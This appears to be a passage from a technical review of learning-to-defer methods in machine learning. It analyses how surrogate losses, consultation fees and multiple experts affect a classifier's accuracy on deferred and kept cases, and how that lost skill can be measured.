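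Mozannar and colleagues accepted this because they wanted a guarantee for models of limited capacity. A loss is realizable-consistent if, whenever a class of models contains a pair that makes no errors, minimising the loss within that class finds such a pair. Their loss has this property for linear models and many neural networks, but the 2020 loss and the one-vs-all loss do not. On synthetic data that a linear pair could classify perfectly, a version of the new loss reached 97.9% system accuracy, compared with 89.1% for the 2020 loss.

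The 2023 paper could not establish whether its new loss is also Bayes-consistent. Mao, Mohri and Zhong report a proof that it is, if the expert's answer depends only on the input. They derive a family of losses, including the 2023 loss, by replacing the logarithm with other decreasing functions.

A small case shows how little this loss settles about the classifier, and it also raises doubts about the proof. Suppose that for some input the expert always gives the first of two labels, which is correct 60% of the time. The expected loss is

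$$-2\big[\,0.6\log(s_1+q)+0.4\log s_2\,\big]$$

This loss is lowest when s_2 = 0.4 and s_1 + q = 0.6, however the 0.6 is divided between the first label and deferral. If deferral gets 0.5 and the first label gets 0.1, the system defers and is right 60% of the time, which is the best possible. But the classifier on its own would choose the second label and be right only 40% of the time. So even a model with unlimited capacity that minimises this loss perfectly can lose its skill on a case it defers.

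If deferral and the first label get 0.3 each, the team does badly as well, because the second label now has the highest probability. The system predicts that label instead of deferring and is wrong 60% of the time, even though the surrogate is still at its minimum. This looks like a counterexample to consistency, as Mao, Mohri and Zhong define it, for the logarithmic version.

Another member of their family avoids that problem. It replaces −log t with 1 − t, and its expected loss works out as

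$$1-\sum_y\eta_y s_y-a\,q$$

Minimizing the loss puts all the probability on the largest of the label chances η_y and the expert's chance a of being correct, so the routing is right. When a is the largest, deferral gets all the probability and every label gets zero, so the loss does not determine which label should rank first. For a single expert, the later losses of Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) have the same formula, and their extension to several experts adds no term to train the classifier separately.

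"Consistent" therefore refers to two different guarantees. The definition Mao, Mohri and Zhong use concerns only the system loss, which does not depend on the classifier's answers to deferred cases. Mozannar and Sontag also prove that the minimiser of the 2020 loss agrees with the best possible classifier on every input, including those it defers.

Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge the cost of their loss. Under the heading "Underfitting The Target", they warn that the classifier might have high error on the deferred cases, and so perhaps on a large part of the data. They offer a version with ordinary cross-entropy mixed in. Their name for the mixing weight is also α, but it is written β here because it does a different job:

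$$L_{RS}^{\beta}=-\beta\log\big(s_y+\mathbf{1}[m=y]\,q\big)-(1-\beta)\log p$$

The second term pulls on p however large q becomes. With p = 0.5, q = 0.9 and an expert who is right, lowering β from 1 to 0.9 raises the pull from 0.105 to 0.295. That is still far below the ordinary pull of 2, so the amount of protection depends heavily on β. Any β below 1 also gives up the realizable guarantee, and Mozannar and colleagues compensate by adjusting the deferral cutoff on a validation set.

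### Blocking the rejector's gradient

Madras and colleagues' original loss adds the classifier's loss and the expert's loss, each weighted by its probability of answering. If the classifier's loss is −log p, where p is the probability it assigns to the correct class, and the rejector defers with probability r, then the gradient with respect to p has magnitude (1 − r)/p, whether or not the expert is right. At p = 0.5 and r = 0.9, that is 0.2, a tenth of what it would be without deferral. If the system always defers a case, the classifier gets no training signal from it.

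Mozannar and Sontag say that their published code instead stops the gradient that would flow from the rejector back into the classifier, and trains the classifier on its own cross-entropy loss alongside the rejector. Stopping the gradient wouldn't be enough if the factor 1 − r still multiplied the classifier's loss. Because the classifier has an ordinary loss of its own, it does not adapt to the expert, and there is no reason to expect it to lose skill on the expert's cases. In effect, this is staged training with both stages running at once.

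When Mozannar and Sontag tested their implementation of the approach on CIFAR-10, the classifier's accuracy was fairly similar on the images it kept and the images it deferred. With experts who knew eight or nine of the ten classes, the best systems deferred more than half the images. The classifier was right on about 89.4% of the images it kept and roughly 86% of all validation images, which suggests an accuracy of about 83 or 84% on the deferred ones.

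The routing was much worse. With experts who knew seven classes or fewer, the system almost never deferred. The classifier's training loss fell towards zero as it memorised the images, while the expert's loss on a wrong answer stayed at about 2.3, so the comparison came to favour keeping a case over deferring it. The failure comes from comparing the two training losses, not from blocking the gradient. Mozannar and Sontag suggest training the classifier and the rejector on separate data as a possible fix.

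### What a guarantee in the limit is worth

The table compares the losses at p = 0.5 and a deferral probability of 0.9. It gives the pull as a percentage of its strength in ordinary training, ignoring constant factors. The last column describes the ideal minimiser, assuming unlimited capacity and data.

| Loss | Pull when the expert is right | Pull when the expert is wrong | Best label guaranteed on deferred cases? |
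|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy with a deferral label, α = 1 | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| The same, α = 0.5 | 50% | 100% | No |
| The same, α = 0 | 0% | 100% | No |
| One-vs-all | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| Blended loss, or the 2023 loss | 5% | 100% | No |
| Weighted sum of the two losses | 10% | 10% | No |
| Weighted sum, as in the published code | 100% | 100% | Yes |

A "No" in the last column means that the loss doesn't guarantee accuracy on deferred cases. The classifier may still be accurate on them, either because it learned them before the rejector started deferring them or because what it learned from similar cases carries over.

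A "Yes" also guarantees less than it seems to, because real models can't represent every possible function. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) cites an example by Long and Servedio from ordinary classification, in which a straight line can separate the classes perfectly. Minimising a Bayes-consistent loss over straight lines still leaves some errors, while a loss without that guarantee removes them all. The same can happen with deferral, as in the four-region example, where the 2020 loss misses a perfect team that the model can represent.

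A model with limited capacity can lose standalone skill under the 2020 loss too. The loss separates into a classifier part and a deferral part only if the network can adjust q without affecting its label predictions. In practice, q depends on how the deferral score compares with the label scores, and one network usually computes all these scores from the same internal features. If that network is small, features that help predict when the expert is right can displace features that help distinguish the labels. Montreuil and colleagues describe a related interference in some losses for several experts, where expert terms enter the gradients of the label scores.

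Large networks may have enough capacity to avoid most of this. On CIFAR-10, Mozannar and Sontag also tried computing the deferral score with a separate network and got identical results. That is mildly reassuring, but they reported results for the whole system and not the classifier's accuracy on deferred images.

On real data, system accuracy barely differs between the losses. In their 2024 paper, Mao, Mohri and Zhong compared six losses, including the 2020 loss, the one-vs-all loss and the 2023 loss, on hate speech detection, reoffending prediction and CIFAR10H. On each dataset, the best and worst system accuracies were less than one percentage point apart, which is often within the variation between runs. They also reported coverage and a measure of accuracy on the kept cases, but readers can't tell from either which of the six classifiers could work without the expert.

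## When does training to defer weaken the classifier on every case?

With a single expert and no penalty for consulting them, the 2020 cross-entropy loss gives every case full weight in training the classifier. If engineers add a penalty for each consultation, or add more experts, the same loss can produce a classifier that is less accurate on all cases, including those it does not defer.

Weakening on every case is underfitting, and it doesn't benefit the system. Unlike skill lost only on deferred cases, it causes extra mistakes on the cases the classifier keeps. These mistakes lower system accuracy, so engineers can notice the problem while the expert is still at work.

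### How a fee adds weight to wrong answers

Consulting the expert often carries a fee. A hospital pays its radiologist, and a small model that passes hard cases to a larger one uses more computing time. Let f be the fee per consultation, measured in mistakes, so that at f = 0.1 ten consultations count as much as one wrong answer.

Mozannar and Sontag derived their loss from a general method for decisions with unequal costs. On each training case, an action's weight is the highest cost of any action minus that action's own cost. The loss is the sum, over all actions, of each action's weight times the negative logarithm of its probability.

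| Action | Cost if the expert is right | Weight | Cost if the expert is wrong | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the true label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 + f |
| Give a wrong label | 1 | 0 | 1 | f |
| Defer | f | 1 − f | 1 + f | 0 |

Without a fee, wrong labels always have zero weight. With one, deferring to a mistaken expert costs more than giving a wrong label, so every wrong label gets a weight of f. For n labels, the loss is

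$$L_f=-\log s_y-f\,\mathbf{1}[m\neq y]\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log s_k-(1-f)\,\mathbf{1}[m=y]\log q$$

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, recognised the middle term as label smoothing, which trains a model towards a mixture of the true label and an even spread over all labels. Engineers who use label smoothing on purpose usually keep the even part small, but here its size depends on the number of classes, because each label gets its own f.

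Suppose one label is certainly correct and the expert is certainly wrong. With n classes, the best probability is then (1 + f)/(1 + nf) for the correct label and f/(1 + nf) for each wrong label. At f = 0.1, the correct label gets 92% with two classes, 55% with ten, 10% with 100 and 1.1% with 1,000. It still ranks first, so the loss remains consistent. But its lead over each wrong label is only 1/(1 + nf), and Narasimhan and colleagues argue that a model trained on limited data can easily rank a wrong label above the correct one.

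The deferral label also shrinks the probabilities of the other labels, as described earlier. A fee changes their ratios as well, so rescaling can't restore the original probabilities. With f = 0.1 and an expert who is always wrong, a label that is certain to be correct can get at most 11 times the probability of an impossible one.

If the expert is right with probability a, the gap between two labels, after rescaling, shrinks by a factor of

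$$1+n\,f\,(1-a)$$

The smoothing disappears where the expert is always right and is strongest where the expert is most often wrong. A good rejector leaves the cases the expert gets wrong to the classifier, so a fee does most harm where the classifier has to answer. With 100 classes, a fee of 0.4 and an expert who is right 94% of the time on half the classes and guesses on the rest, the gap shrinks by a factor of 3.4 on the classes the expert knows and by a factor of 40.6 on the others.

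Narasimhan and colleagues mainly analyse a looser version of the loss, which smooths every case. They credit Hussein Mozannar with pointing out that the original loss does not smooth the cases the expert gets right.

### Taking the fee out of the classifier's training

Narasimhan and colleagues tested the looser version on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They used a small network (ResNet-8) as the classifier and a larger one (ResNet-32) as the expert, and varied the fee from 0 to 1. As the fee rose, the classifier's accuracy fell even on its own training images, and its probabilities spread more evenly over the labels. *Post-hoc Estimators* reports the same problem for the one-vs-all loss in its supplementary material, where the change is sharper as soon as the fee is above zero. The effect does not occur without a fee, or when the loss treats the expert as perfect.

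Their cure is to train the classifier as if consulting were free and bring in the fee afterwards. They do this in two ways. One is threshold correction, where the network estimates the label probabilities and the expert's chance of error, and the system defers when

$$1-\max_y \hat\eta_y(x)\;>\;\hat e(x)+f$$

Here η̂ is the estimated label probability and ê is the estimated chance that the expert is wrong. Changing the fee changes only this comparison, so one trained network works for every fee. The other option is to freeze the classifier and train a new rejector whose loss includes the fee.

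On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes), both methods mostly beat the older losses, with the largest gains when the system deferred few images. Threshold correction did slightly better than retraining the rejector on these datasets. It did worse on an artificial task with linear models, because they could not estimate the label probabilities well.

Narasimhan and colleagues judged the remedies by the combined accuracy of classifier and expert, plotted against the share of images deferred. Combined accuracy approaches the classifier's standalone accuracy as deferral approaches zero, so the plots still give some information about the classifier. At high fees, the older losses did much worse than the same small network trained normally and never allowed to defer. The remedies are designed to remove the fee's effect on the classifier, but they don't repair anything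 that went wrong in the free-consultation stage. Narasimhan and colleagues acknowledge that a poor base classifier makes the final system poor too.

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses*, wanted a loss that handles the fee in a single round of training. They noticed that the deferral decision only compares the expert with the best label. The fee therefore has to raise the weight of that one label, and raising all the others is unnecessary. Nobody knows the best label in advance, so their loss uses whichever label the network currently ranks first:

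$$\tilde L_f=-\log s_y-f\,\mathbf{1}[m\neq y]\,\log\Big(\max_k s_k\Big)-(1-f)\,\mathbf{1}[m=y]\log q$$

The number of classes no longer matters. When the loss is minimized, a label that is certain to be correct gets 100% of the label probability, even with 1,000 classes and an expert who is always wrong.

The proof that the loss is consistent concerns only its minimum, and a training run might settle elsewhere. Suppose two labels have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the fee is 0.4 and the expert is always wrong. If the network ranks the second label first, that label's weight is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, against 0.6 for the more likely label, so training reinforces the wrong order. This can happen only on ambiguous cases, where the gap between the labels' probabilities is smaller than f(1 − a).

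In practice the loss worked well. Liu and colleagues trained a 28-layer network on CIFAR-100 with the expert from the example above, who is right 94% of the time on half the classes. Their published error includes the fees, which would make any system look worse as f rises. Subtracting the fee times the share of images deferred leaves the system's actual mistakes:

| Loss | Mistakes at f = 0.1 | Mistakes at f = 0.4 |
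|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 20.2% | 30.2% |
| Cross-entropy, revised | 18.7% | 19.6% |
| One-vs-all | 22.3% | 40.6% |
| One-vs-all, revised | 21.8% | 22.1% |

On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the same increase in the fee raised the error of the classifier trained with the old one-vs-all loss (with data augmentation) by only about 2 points, compared with 18 here. Liu and colleagues attribute the smaller rise to the easier task. The number of classes probably matters too, since at f = 0.4 the gap between labels on the classes the expert doesn't know shrinks by a factor of 4.6 on CIFAR-10, compared with 40.6 here.

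They also plotted the classifier's own error on all images with deferral switched off. As the fee rose, this error stayed nearly flat for the revised losses and climbed for the old ones, steeply on CIFAR-100. So this remedy has passed a test on all cases. But the comparison doesn't include a classifier trained without an expert, so we can't tell whether the revised losses reach full standalone accuracy.

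### More experts, worse classifier

A team with several experts can have the same problem without any fee. The usual extension of the cross-entropy loss has one deferral label for each expert, and it adds a term for every expert who gets the case right. Write q_j for the probability of deferring to expert j, m_j for that expert's answer and a_j for the chance that it is correct. The loss and its best label probabilities are

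$$L_J=-\log s_y-\sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathbf{1}[m_j=y]\log q_j,\qquad s_y=\frac{\eta_y}{1+\sum_j a_j}$$

Adding one expert who is right 85% of the time divides every label probability by 1.85. Adding ten such experts divides it by 9.5, so a lead of 20 percentage points between two labels shrinks to about 2. More experts can't make the best possible system worse, because it can ignore them. But *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found in its tests that adding experts made the trained system worse, and attributes this to the flattening of the label probabilities.

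They demonstrated this on ImageNet with a small network called MobileNet-v2 and simulated "dog experts". Each expert specialised in five breeds, was right on 75% of other dogs and guessed on everything else. In an opening demonstration the experts were right on 85% of their own breeds, and the accuracy of both the system and the classifier fell as more of them joined. In the main runs, the figure for their own breeds was 88%. System accuracy in those runs was:

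| Experts | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with PiCCE | One-vs-all | One-vs-all with PiCCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57.3% | 57.9% | 54.2% | 57.6% |
| 12 | 53.6% | 58.5% | 42.3% | 57.6% |
| 20 | 52.0% | 58.7% | 33.4% | 57.8% |

The one-vs-all figures also prove that accuracy fell on the images the classifier kept, where specialising should have raised it. With four experts, the classifier kept 88.45% of images, and the system made mistakes on 45.77% of all images. Even if all those mistakes were on kept images, the classifier was right on at least 48% of what it kept. With 20 experts, the classifier kept 83.90%, and the system was right on 33.44% of all images. Even if all those correct answers came from the classifier, it was right on at most 40% of what it kept.

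### Picking one correct expert

PiCCE, short for "Pick the Confident and Correct Expert", is the remedy that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2026. For each training case, it works as follows:

1. Find the experts whose answers match the true label.
2. Among those, pick the one with the highest deferral score in the network at that moment.
3. Add the deferral term for that expert only. If no expert is right, add none.

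Picking the highest-scoring expert from only the correct ones keeps the loss continuous, because two experts' terms are equal at the point where they swap places. The simpler rule that the 2024 remedy suggests, picking the highest-scoring expert whether or not that expert is right, fails because the loss can jump. If a correct and a mistaken expert have almost equal scores, a tiny change in the network can swap them and switch the whole term on or off.

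With PiCCE, the divisor becomes 1 plus the probability that at least one expert is right, so it can never exceed 2. Liu and colleagues prove that the ideal classifier then ranks the most probable label first on every input, including those it defers. They also prove that the routing is right, but only under a further condition. Roughly, adding the best expert to any group of the others must raise the chance of at least one correct answer by more than adding any other expert would.

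The results with human annotators follow the same pattern as the dog experiment. On MiceBone, a set of microscope images of collagen fibres, increasing the number of annotators from two to eight raised the system error from 15.2% to 16.7% with the cross-entropy loss but lowered it from 15.2% to 13.4% with PiCCE. On Chaoyang, a set of colon tissue images, the error rose from 1.3% to 3.4% with the cross-entropy loss and from 1.2% to 2.0% with PiCCE, although only two of the experts were real pathologists and the rest were simulated copies.

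Liu and colleagues also plotted the classifier's accuracy on all images for each of these datasets. Accuracy fell as the number of experts grew under the old losses but stayed about level under PiCCE. As in the 2024 work, they did not compare the classifier with one trained without experts.

### Is flattening the whole explanation?

The divisor is real, but it can't be the whole cause. The cross-entropy loss for several experts splits in the same way as the one for a single expert. With Q for the total probability of deferring,

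$$L_J=-\log p+\Big(-\log(1-Q)-\sum_j\mathbf{1}[m_j=y]\log q_j\Big)$$

so the pull on p is 1/p however many experts there are. Rescaling the label probabilities to add up to 1 removes the divisor completely, which it could not do for a fee. The one-vs-all loss has no divisor at all, yet it did worst in the dog experiment.

The size of the divisor also doesn't match where the harm occurred. With 20 dog experts, the divisor is about 16 on photographs of dogs but only 1.02 on other images, where the experts guess among 1,000 classes. Most of the images the classifier kept can't have been dogs, because dogs make up only 120 of the 1,000 classes.

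Montreuil and colleagues derive the same divisor and add a second mechanism that fits this pattern better. Under the cross-entropy loss, the total weight of a training case is 1 plus the number of experts who get it right. If six of eight experts are right, the case counts seven times as much as in ordinary training. In the dog experiment, dog photographs are 12% of the data, but by this calculation they carry about 35% of the training weight with four experts and 68% with 20. The extra weight goes to the deferral scores, but in a shared network, learning which expert to trust on dogs can crowd out learning to recognise everything else.

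They also include the comparison missing from the earlier work, a classifier of the same design trained with no experts. On CIFAR-10 they simulated experts of whom the best was right about 70% of the time, on images chosen at random. No kind of image suited these experts, so the classifier had little reason to specialise, and a fall in its accuracy is more likely to be underfitting than lost skill. Its accuracy on all images was:

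| Training loss | 8 experts | 16 experts | 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experts | 91.0% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| Decoupled | 90.9% | 90.9% | 90.8% |
| Cross-entropy | 90.2% | 89.5% | 87.2% |
| PiCCE | 88.8% | 89.5% | 88.0% |
| One-vs-all | 87.5% | 85.9% | 84.4% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 83.1% | 77.2% | 68.0% |

PiCCE largely stops the classifier's accuracy from falling as experts are added, but the classifier remains 1.6 to 2.8 points less accurate than one trained alone. With eight experts, it is even less accurate than the one trained with the plain cross-entropy loss that PiCCE was meant to repair. PiCCE's routing also lowers accuracy, since the system was right on only about 86% of images when its classifier alone would have been right on 88% or more. Montreuil and colleagues trace one routing fault to how PiCCE chooses among experts when several are right. Training raises the chosen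 expert's score and lowers the others', so a specialist who is repeatedly passed over for a generalist may never get any cases.

The asymmetric softmax, a loss designed to better estimate the expert's accuracy, weakens the classifier for another reason. Its expert terms contain the label scores, so errors in predicting the experts directly affect the classifier's training, and these errors add up as the number of experts grows.

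In another test, they froze a network already trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted only the final layer, using real annotators from CIFAR10H. Most classifiers then stayed near the 88.9% accuracy of the one trained alone, as one would expect if much of the harm comes through shared features. However, the one-vs-all loss averaged 79.9% with ten annotators, and the spread across the five random draws of annotators matches four results near 89% and one near 44%. The cross-entropy average of 74.2% with 20 annotators is also consistent with a single collapse. Neither flattening nor extra weight obviously predicts isolated failures like these.

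The decoupled loss is their own proposal. It trains the labels with ordinary cross-entropy and gives each expert a separate yes-or-no output for whether that expert is right:

$$L_{\text{dec}}=-\log p-\frac{\lambda}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Big(\mathbf{1}[m_j=y]\log u_j+\mathbf{1}[m_j\neq y]\log(1-u_j)\Big)$$

Here u_j is the estimated chance that expert j is right, and λ sets the experts' total weight. The label scores and expert scores don't share a softmax, so neither appears in the other's gradient. They still share a network, so sharing features isn't harmful in itself. On Covertype, where the task is to predict forest type from map data and the experts are five trained models, the decoupled classifier reached 94.1% accuracy on its own, compared with 92.9% for one trained without experts and 91.1% for PiCCE. Learning to predict when the other models are right may have helped the network learn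 something useful about the forests. With a single expert, no fee and λ = 1, the decoupled loss is the same as the hybrid loss that Narasimhan and colleagues used for threshold correction in 2022.

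## How is the lost skill measured, and how much has been found?

Lost skill is a gap between two classifiers on the same cases, so measuring it takes a second classifier that learned without the expert. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the classifier and rejector jointly. Train a comparison classifier of the same design on the same cases and labels, without the expert.
2. Run the rejector over a test set with known right answers, at the threshold it will have in service, and set aside the cases it defers.
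3. Switch deferral off and make both classifiers answer those cases.
4. Subtract the joint classifier's accuracy from the comparison classifier's.

The threshold matters because it determines which cases count as deferred. Two classifiers have "the same design" only if they also had the same earlier training on other data, since a network can learn a great deal from that data before the expert is involved. Accuracy also varies slightly by chance between runs of the same training procedure, so a half-point gap from a single run isn't evidence of lost skill.

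Papers that switch deferral off often give only accuracy over the whole test set. Let A be the joint classifier's standalone accuracy, mark the comparison classifier's accuracies with a small circle, and let c be coverage as before. Then

$$\text{lost skill}=\frac{(A^{\circ}-A)+c\,(A_{\text{kept}}-A^{\circ}_{\text{kept}})}{1-c}$$

In the invented hospital, joint training lowers standalone accuracy by 9 points overall but raises it by 2.5 points on the kept X-rays, so the loss on the deferred X-rays is (9 + 0.6 × 2.5)/0.4 = 26.25 points, as before. If the kept-case accuracies are missing, dividing the 9 points by the share deferred gives a lower limit of 22.5 points, provided the joint classifier is at least as accurate as the other on the cases it keeps.

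Few papers on deferral provide even this information. In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024) complained that researchers judged new systems by the final accuracy of the human and the model together.

### Why accuracy on kept cases misleads

Papers that report a figure for the classifier usually give its accuracy on the cases it keeps. That accuracy can rise while the classifier loses skill on other cases, either because the classifier specialises in the cases it keeps or because the rejector defers more of the hard cases.

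Mozannar and Sontag's results on CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes, show how strong the second effect is. Their simulated expert is right 94% of the time on the first k classes and guesses on the rest. They compared joint training under their cross-entropy loss to a staged system that trains its classifier without regard to the expert.

| Classes the expert knows | Joint: coverage | Joint: accuracy on kept | Staged: coverage | Staged: accuracy on kept |
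|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.2% | 82.4% | 99.2% | 79.0% |
| 50 | 74.5% | 86.4% | 86.7% | 84.6% |
| 90 | 52.2% | 92.4% | 72.4% | 92.1% |
| 100 | 49.1% | 94.6% | 63.3% | 95.0% |

The expert doesn't affect what the staged classifier learns, so the classifier's skill should be about the same in every row. Its accuracy on the cases it keeps still rises from 79.0% to 95.0%, because a better expert takes more of the difficult photographs.

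In the joint system whose expert knows 90 classes, the classifier keeps 52% of the test photographs and gets 92.4% of those right. An ordinary network of the same kind gets 79.28% of all test photographs right. To match that, the joint classifier would need to be right on 65% of the photographs it defers. If it were right on only 40% of them, its accuracy on all test photographs would be about 12 points lower than the ordinary network's, but every number in its row of the table would be the same.

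A low score on deferred cases wouldn't prove a loss either. If the staged classifier in the same row is right on about 79% of all photographs, it must be right on only about 45% of those it defers, even though it was trained without an expert. The cross-entropy loss also still applies at full weight to the expert's cases, which is some reason to expect that the joint classifier lost little accuracy, but these results can't confirm that.

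### The 86% figure

In Mozannar and Sontag's CIFAR-10 experiments, a classifier from a deferral system got roughly 86% of all validation images right on its own, while their ordinary network got 90.47% of the test images right. The difference of four or five points could be skill lost to the expert, but the two figures come from different sets of images.

That reading is wrong. The 86% comes from their version of the method of Madras and colleagues, in which the expert can't affect what the classifier learns. They also took the figure from around the 100th of 200 passes through the training data, because the system stopped deferring later on. With weaker experts, the method almost never deferred, so the system's final accuracy of 90.40% was practically the classifier's own, and it was nearly identical to the ordinary network's. The classifier at 86% most likely hadn't finished learning.

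### Galaxies and lymph nodes

Wilder and colleagues came closer in 2020, when they compared jointly and separately trained models on their galaxy task, with and without human help.

The experiment used 10,000 galaxy images for training and 4,000 for testing, each described by visual features that earlier work had extracted. The right answer was the consensus of more than 30 volunteers, and the "human" was one volunteer, who could be wrong. Each model in this comparison had three networks. One predicted the class from the image, a second predicted what the human would answer, and a third predicted the class from the image and the human's answer together. The system consulted the human when the expected improvement was worth more than the fee for doing so. In the fixed version each network learned its own task, while in the joint version all three trained on the team's loss.

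On class 3 of the five, the joint model made more errors than the fixed model when both worked alone, but fewer when the human was available. The joint system consulted the human slightly more often on that class, but Wilder and colleagues argue that this can't account for the improvement. Within the class, the joint model seems to have become less accurate on some galaxies that people classify well and more accurate on other galaxies.

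This is direct evidence of the trade, since it uses a proper comparison model and measures errors without human help. But the comparison is by class, and only some class 3 galaxies went to the human. The rise in errors over the whole class therefore combines losses on those galaxies with any gains on the ones left to the model. The loss on the deferred galaxies alone was probably larger.

The lymph node slides came from CAMELYON16, a public competition. A panel of pathologists had judged 127 of them under realistic time pressure, and a pathologist with unlimited time provided the correct answers. Another 270 slides, which the panel had not judged, were used for earlier training. A small decision tree fitted to the panel's errors used only two features of the slides to identify a group containing 10% of the slides and over 68% of the errors.

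The joint model made no errors in this region, while the fixed model had an error rate of 0.29. But the region contains only about 13 of the 127 slides, so that rate corresponds to around four slides. The joint model made extra errors where the pathologists were almost perfect, which fits the pattern that lost skill should produce. But the regions are based on the pathologists' mistakes rather than the rejector's decisions, so they don't exactly match the kept and deferred cases.

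Wilder and colleagues measured the gain to the team much more thoroughly than the cost to the classifier. They varied the fee from 0 to 0.2 and calculated how much joint training reduced the total of errors and fees:

| Task | Network | Smallest reduction | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies | One layer | 21.8% | 38.9% | 73.3% |
| Galaxies | Two layers, 50 hidden units | 2.1% | 9.0% | 14.0% |
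| Galaxies | Two layers, 100 hidden units | −1.1% | 8.9% | 13.5% |
| Slides | One layer | −3.1% | 4.5% | 10.4% |
| Slides | Two layers, 20 hidden units | 0.3% | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| Slides | Two layers, 50 hidden units | 0.0% | 0.03% | 2.3% |

The gains shrink as the networks grow, and for the two-layer models on the slides they never get far above 2%. With so few slides, some of those differences could be chance. The larger networks may well have lost less skill too, since they had less reason to specialise, but this doesn't follow from the table. A classifier can get worse at the deferred cases even when the team gains nothing from joint training. The lymph node regions come from the slide network with 50 hidden units, whose average gain was almost zero.

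### What a model gives up during training

Okati and colleagues observed specialisation as it happened. Besides the artificial curve described earlier, they tested their method on 24,783 tweets, which people had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, and on 10,000 galaxy images in two classes.

At several points in training, Okati and colleagues plotted the model's loss against the human's for 500 randomly chosen training examples. Early on, the model's loss was similar across the examples. Later, it was low on the examples the model kept and high on those it handed to the human. They write that the model "gives up" on the examples it hands over.

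Part of that pattern results from how the method selects examples to defer. It defers those on which the model's loss exceeds the human's by the most, so deferred examples would tend to have high losses even if the model never changed. The change over time is better evidence, because the early model, which was still being fitted to most of the data, is a rough comparison.

The plots also show loss on training examples, which can't be converted into accuracy on new ones. If a galaxy has two possible classes and a model gives the right one a probability of 0.49, the cross-entropy loss is 0.71. At 0.01, the loss is 4.6. The model is wrong in both cases, so loss can rise sixfold without changing accuracy. Okati and colleagues measured test errors only for the model and the humans together.

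### When the human decides whom to trust

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, studied a setup without a rejector. A person sees the model's recommendation and confidence, then either accepts the recommendation or solves the case unaided. Despite this difference, they reported how team training affects the classifier's own accuracy.

The person in their experiments is simulated. In the main setting, this person is always right, but solving a case costs half a unit of effort. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. It then pays to accept a recommendation when the model's confidence is at least 0.75. If p is the probability that the model gives to the right answer, the team's expected utility on a case is

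$$\psi=\begin{cases}2p-1 & \text{if the model's confidence is at least }0.75\\ 0.5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Below the threshold the value is constant, so the model's answer has no effect on it. Solved cases thus play the same part as deferred ones. Because the training signal is zero there, and a new model starts out unsure of nearly everything, Bansal and colleagues had to begin from a model already trained for accuracy. They then compared the two models over 50 random splits of each dataset. For linear models on the four real datasets, the results were:

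| Task | Accuracy before team training | Change in accuracy | Change in expected utility | Change in actual utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk (FICO) | 72.9% | −24.7 points | +0.013 | −0.075 |
| Reoffending | 66.9% | −17.0 points | +0.015 | −0.020 |
| Credit (German data) | 75.4% | −1.5 points | 0 | −0.019 |
| Death in hospital (MIMIC) | 88.1% | −0.4 points | +0.066 | −0.035 |

The two large drops in accuracy are entirely lost skill rather than specialisation, because the person ended up solving every case, which in effect means every case was deferred. On the FICO data, the model learned to have low confidence on every case, and its expected utility rose from 0.487 to 0.500, exactly what the person achieves without a model. The same thing happened on the reoffending data. The two classifiers ended up at 48.2% and 49.9% accuracy on yes-or-no questions, which makes them useless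 alone. This probably happened because the team objective did nothing to maintain accuracy below the threshold, while the usual penalty on large weights kept pushing the model towards giving both answers equal probability.

The small drop in accuracy on the MIMIC data is weak evidence that little skill was lost. Only 13% of those patients died, so a model that always predicts survival is right 87% of the time, which left accuracy little room to fall. The team-trained model still specialised on this data, giving more confident predictions and losing accuracy on the cases it was unsure of.

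The last column is a serious problem for the method. The classifiers in these experiments gave up accuracy, yet the teams' actual utility fell on all four real datasets, for both linear models and small neural networks. Expected utility uses the model's own probabilities, while actual utility counts right and wrong decisions. Both subtract a penalty for the person's effort. If the model is right and the person accepts, raising its confidence from 0.80 to 0.95 increases expected utility from 0.6 to 0.9 without changing any decision. Bansal and colleagues reproduced the mismatch between expected and actual utility with an exhaustive search over simple linear models, so poor optimisation isn't the whole cause. On the FICO and reoffending data, the team's decisions were all correct, but the penalty for the person's effort on every case outweighed the benefit of avoiding mistakes.

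### Seven systems with deferral switched off

Palomba and colleagues published much of the data needed to measure lost skill, though that wasn't their aim. They trained seven systems on five datasets and reported accuracy at every tenth of coverage. At full coverage nothing goes to the human, so accuracy there is the classifier's standalone accuracy. Two of the seven systems train their classifier without regard to the human and can serve as comparisons. One defers when the classifier is unsure, and the other is the staged method of Raghu and colleagues.

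The table gives each classifier's standalone accuracy relative to that of the staged method's classifier. For the X-rays, where the task is to spot airspace opacities, the differences are calculated from the human's lead over each classifier on all images.

| Training method | Synthetic | CIFAR10H | Galaxies | Hate speech | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defer when unsure (no expert in training) | +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
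| Cross-entropy with a deferral label | −0.8 | 0.0 | −1.8 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| One-vs-all | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| The 2023 loss | +3.4 | 0.0 | −0.2 | +0.3 | −1.0 |
| Method of Okati and colleagues | +2.9 | −3.0 | −0.7 | −6.3 | −16.0 |
| Asymmetric softmax | +5.2 | −1.0 | +0.3 | −3.4 | −33.0 |

The two classifiers in the first row differ by 0.3 to 0.6 points, which gives a rough idea of the variation due to chance, since neither learned anything from the human. Each system had only one training run on one split of the data, and the test sets for the galaxies and CIFAR10H had about 2,000 images, so even the 1.8-point difference on the galaxies could be noise.

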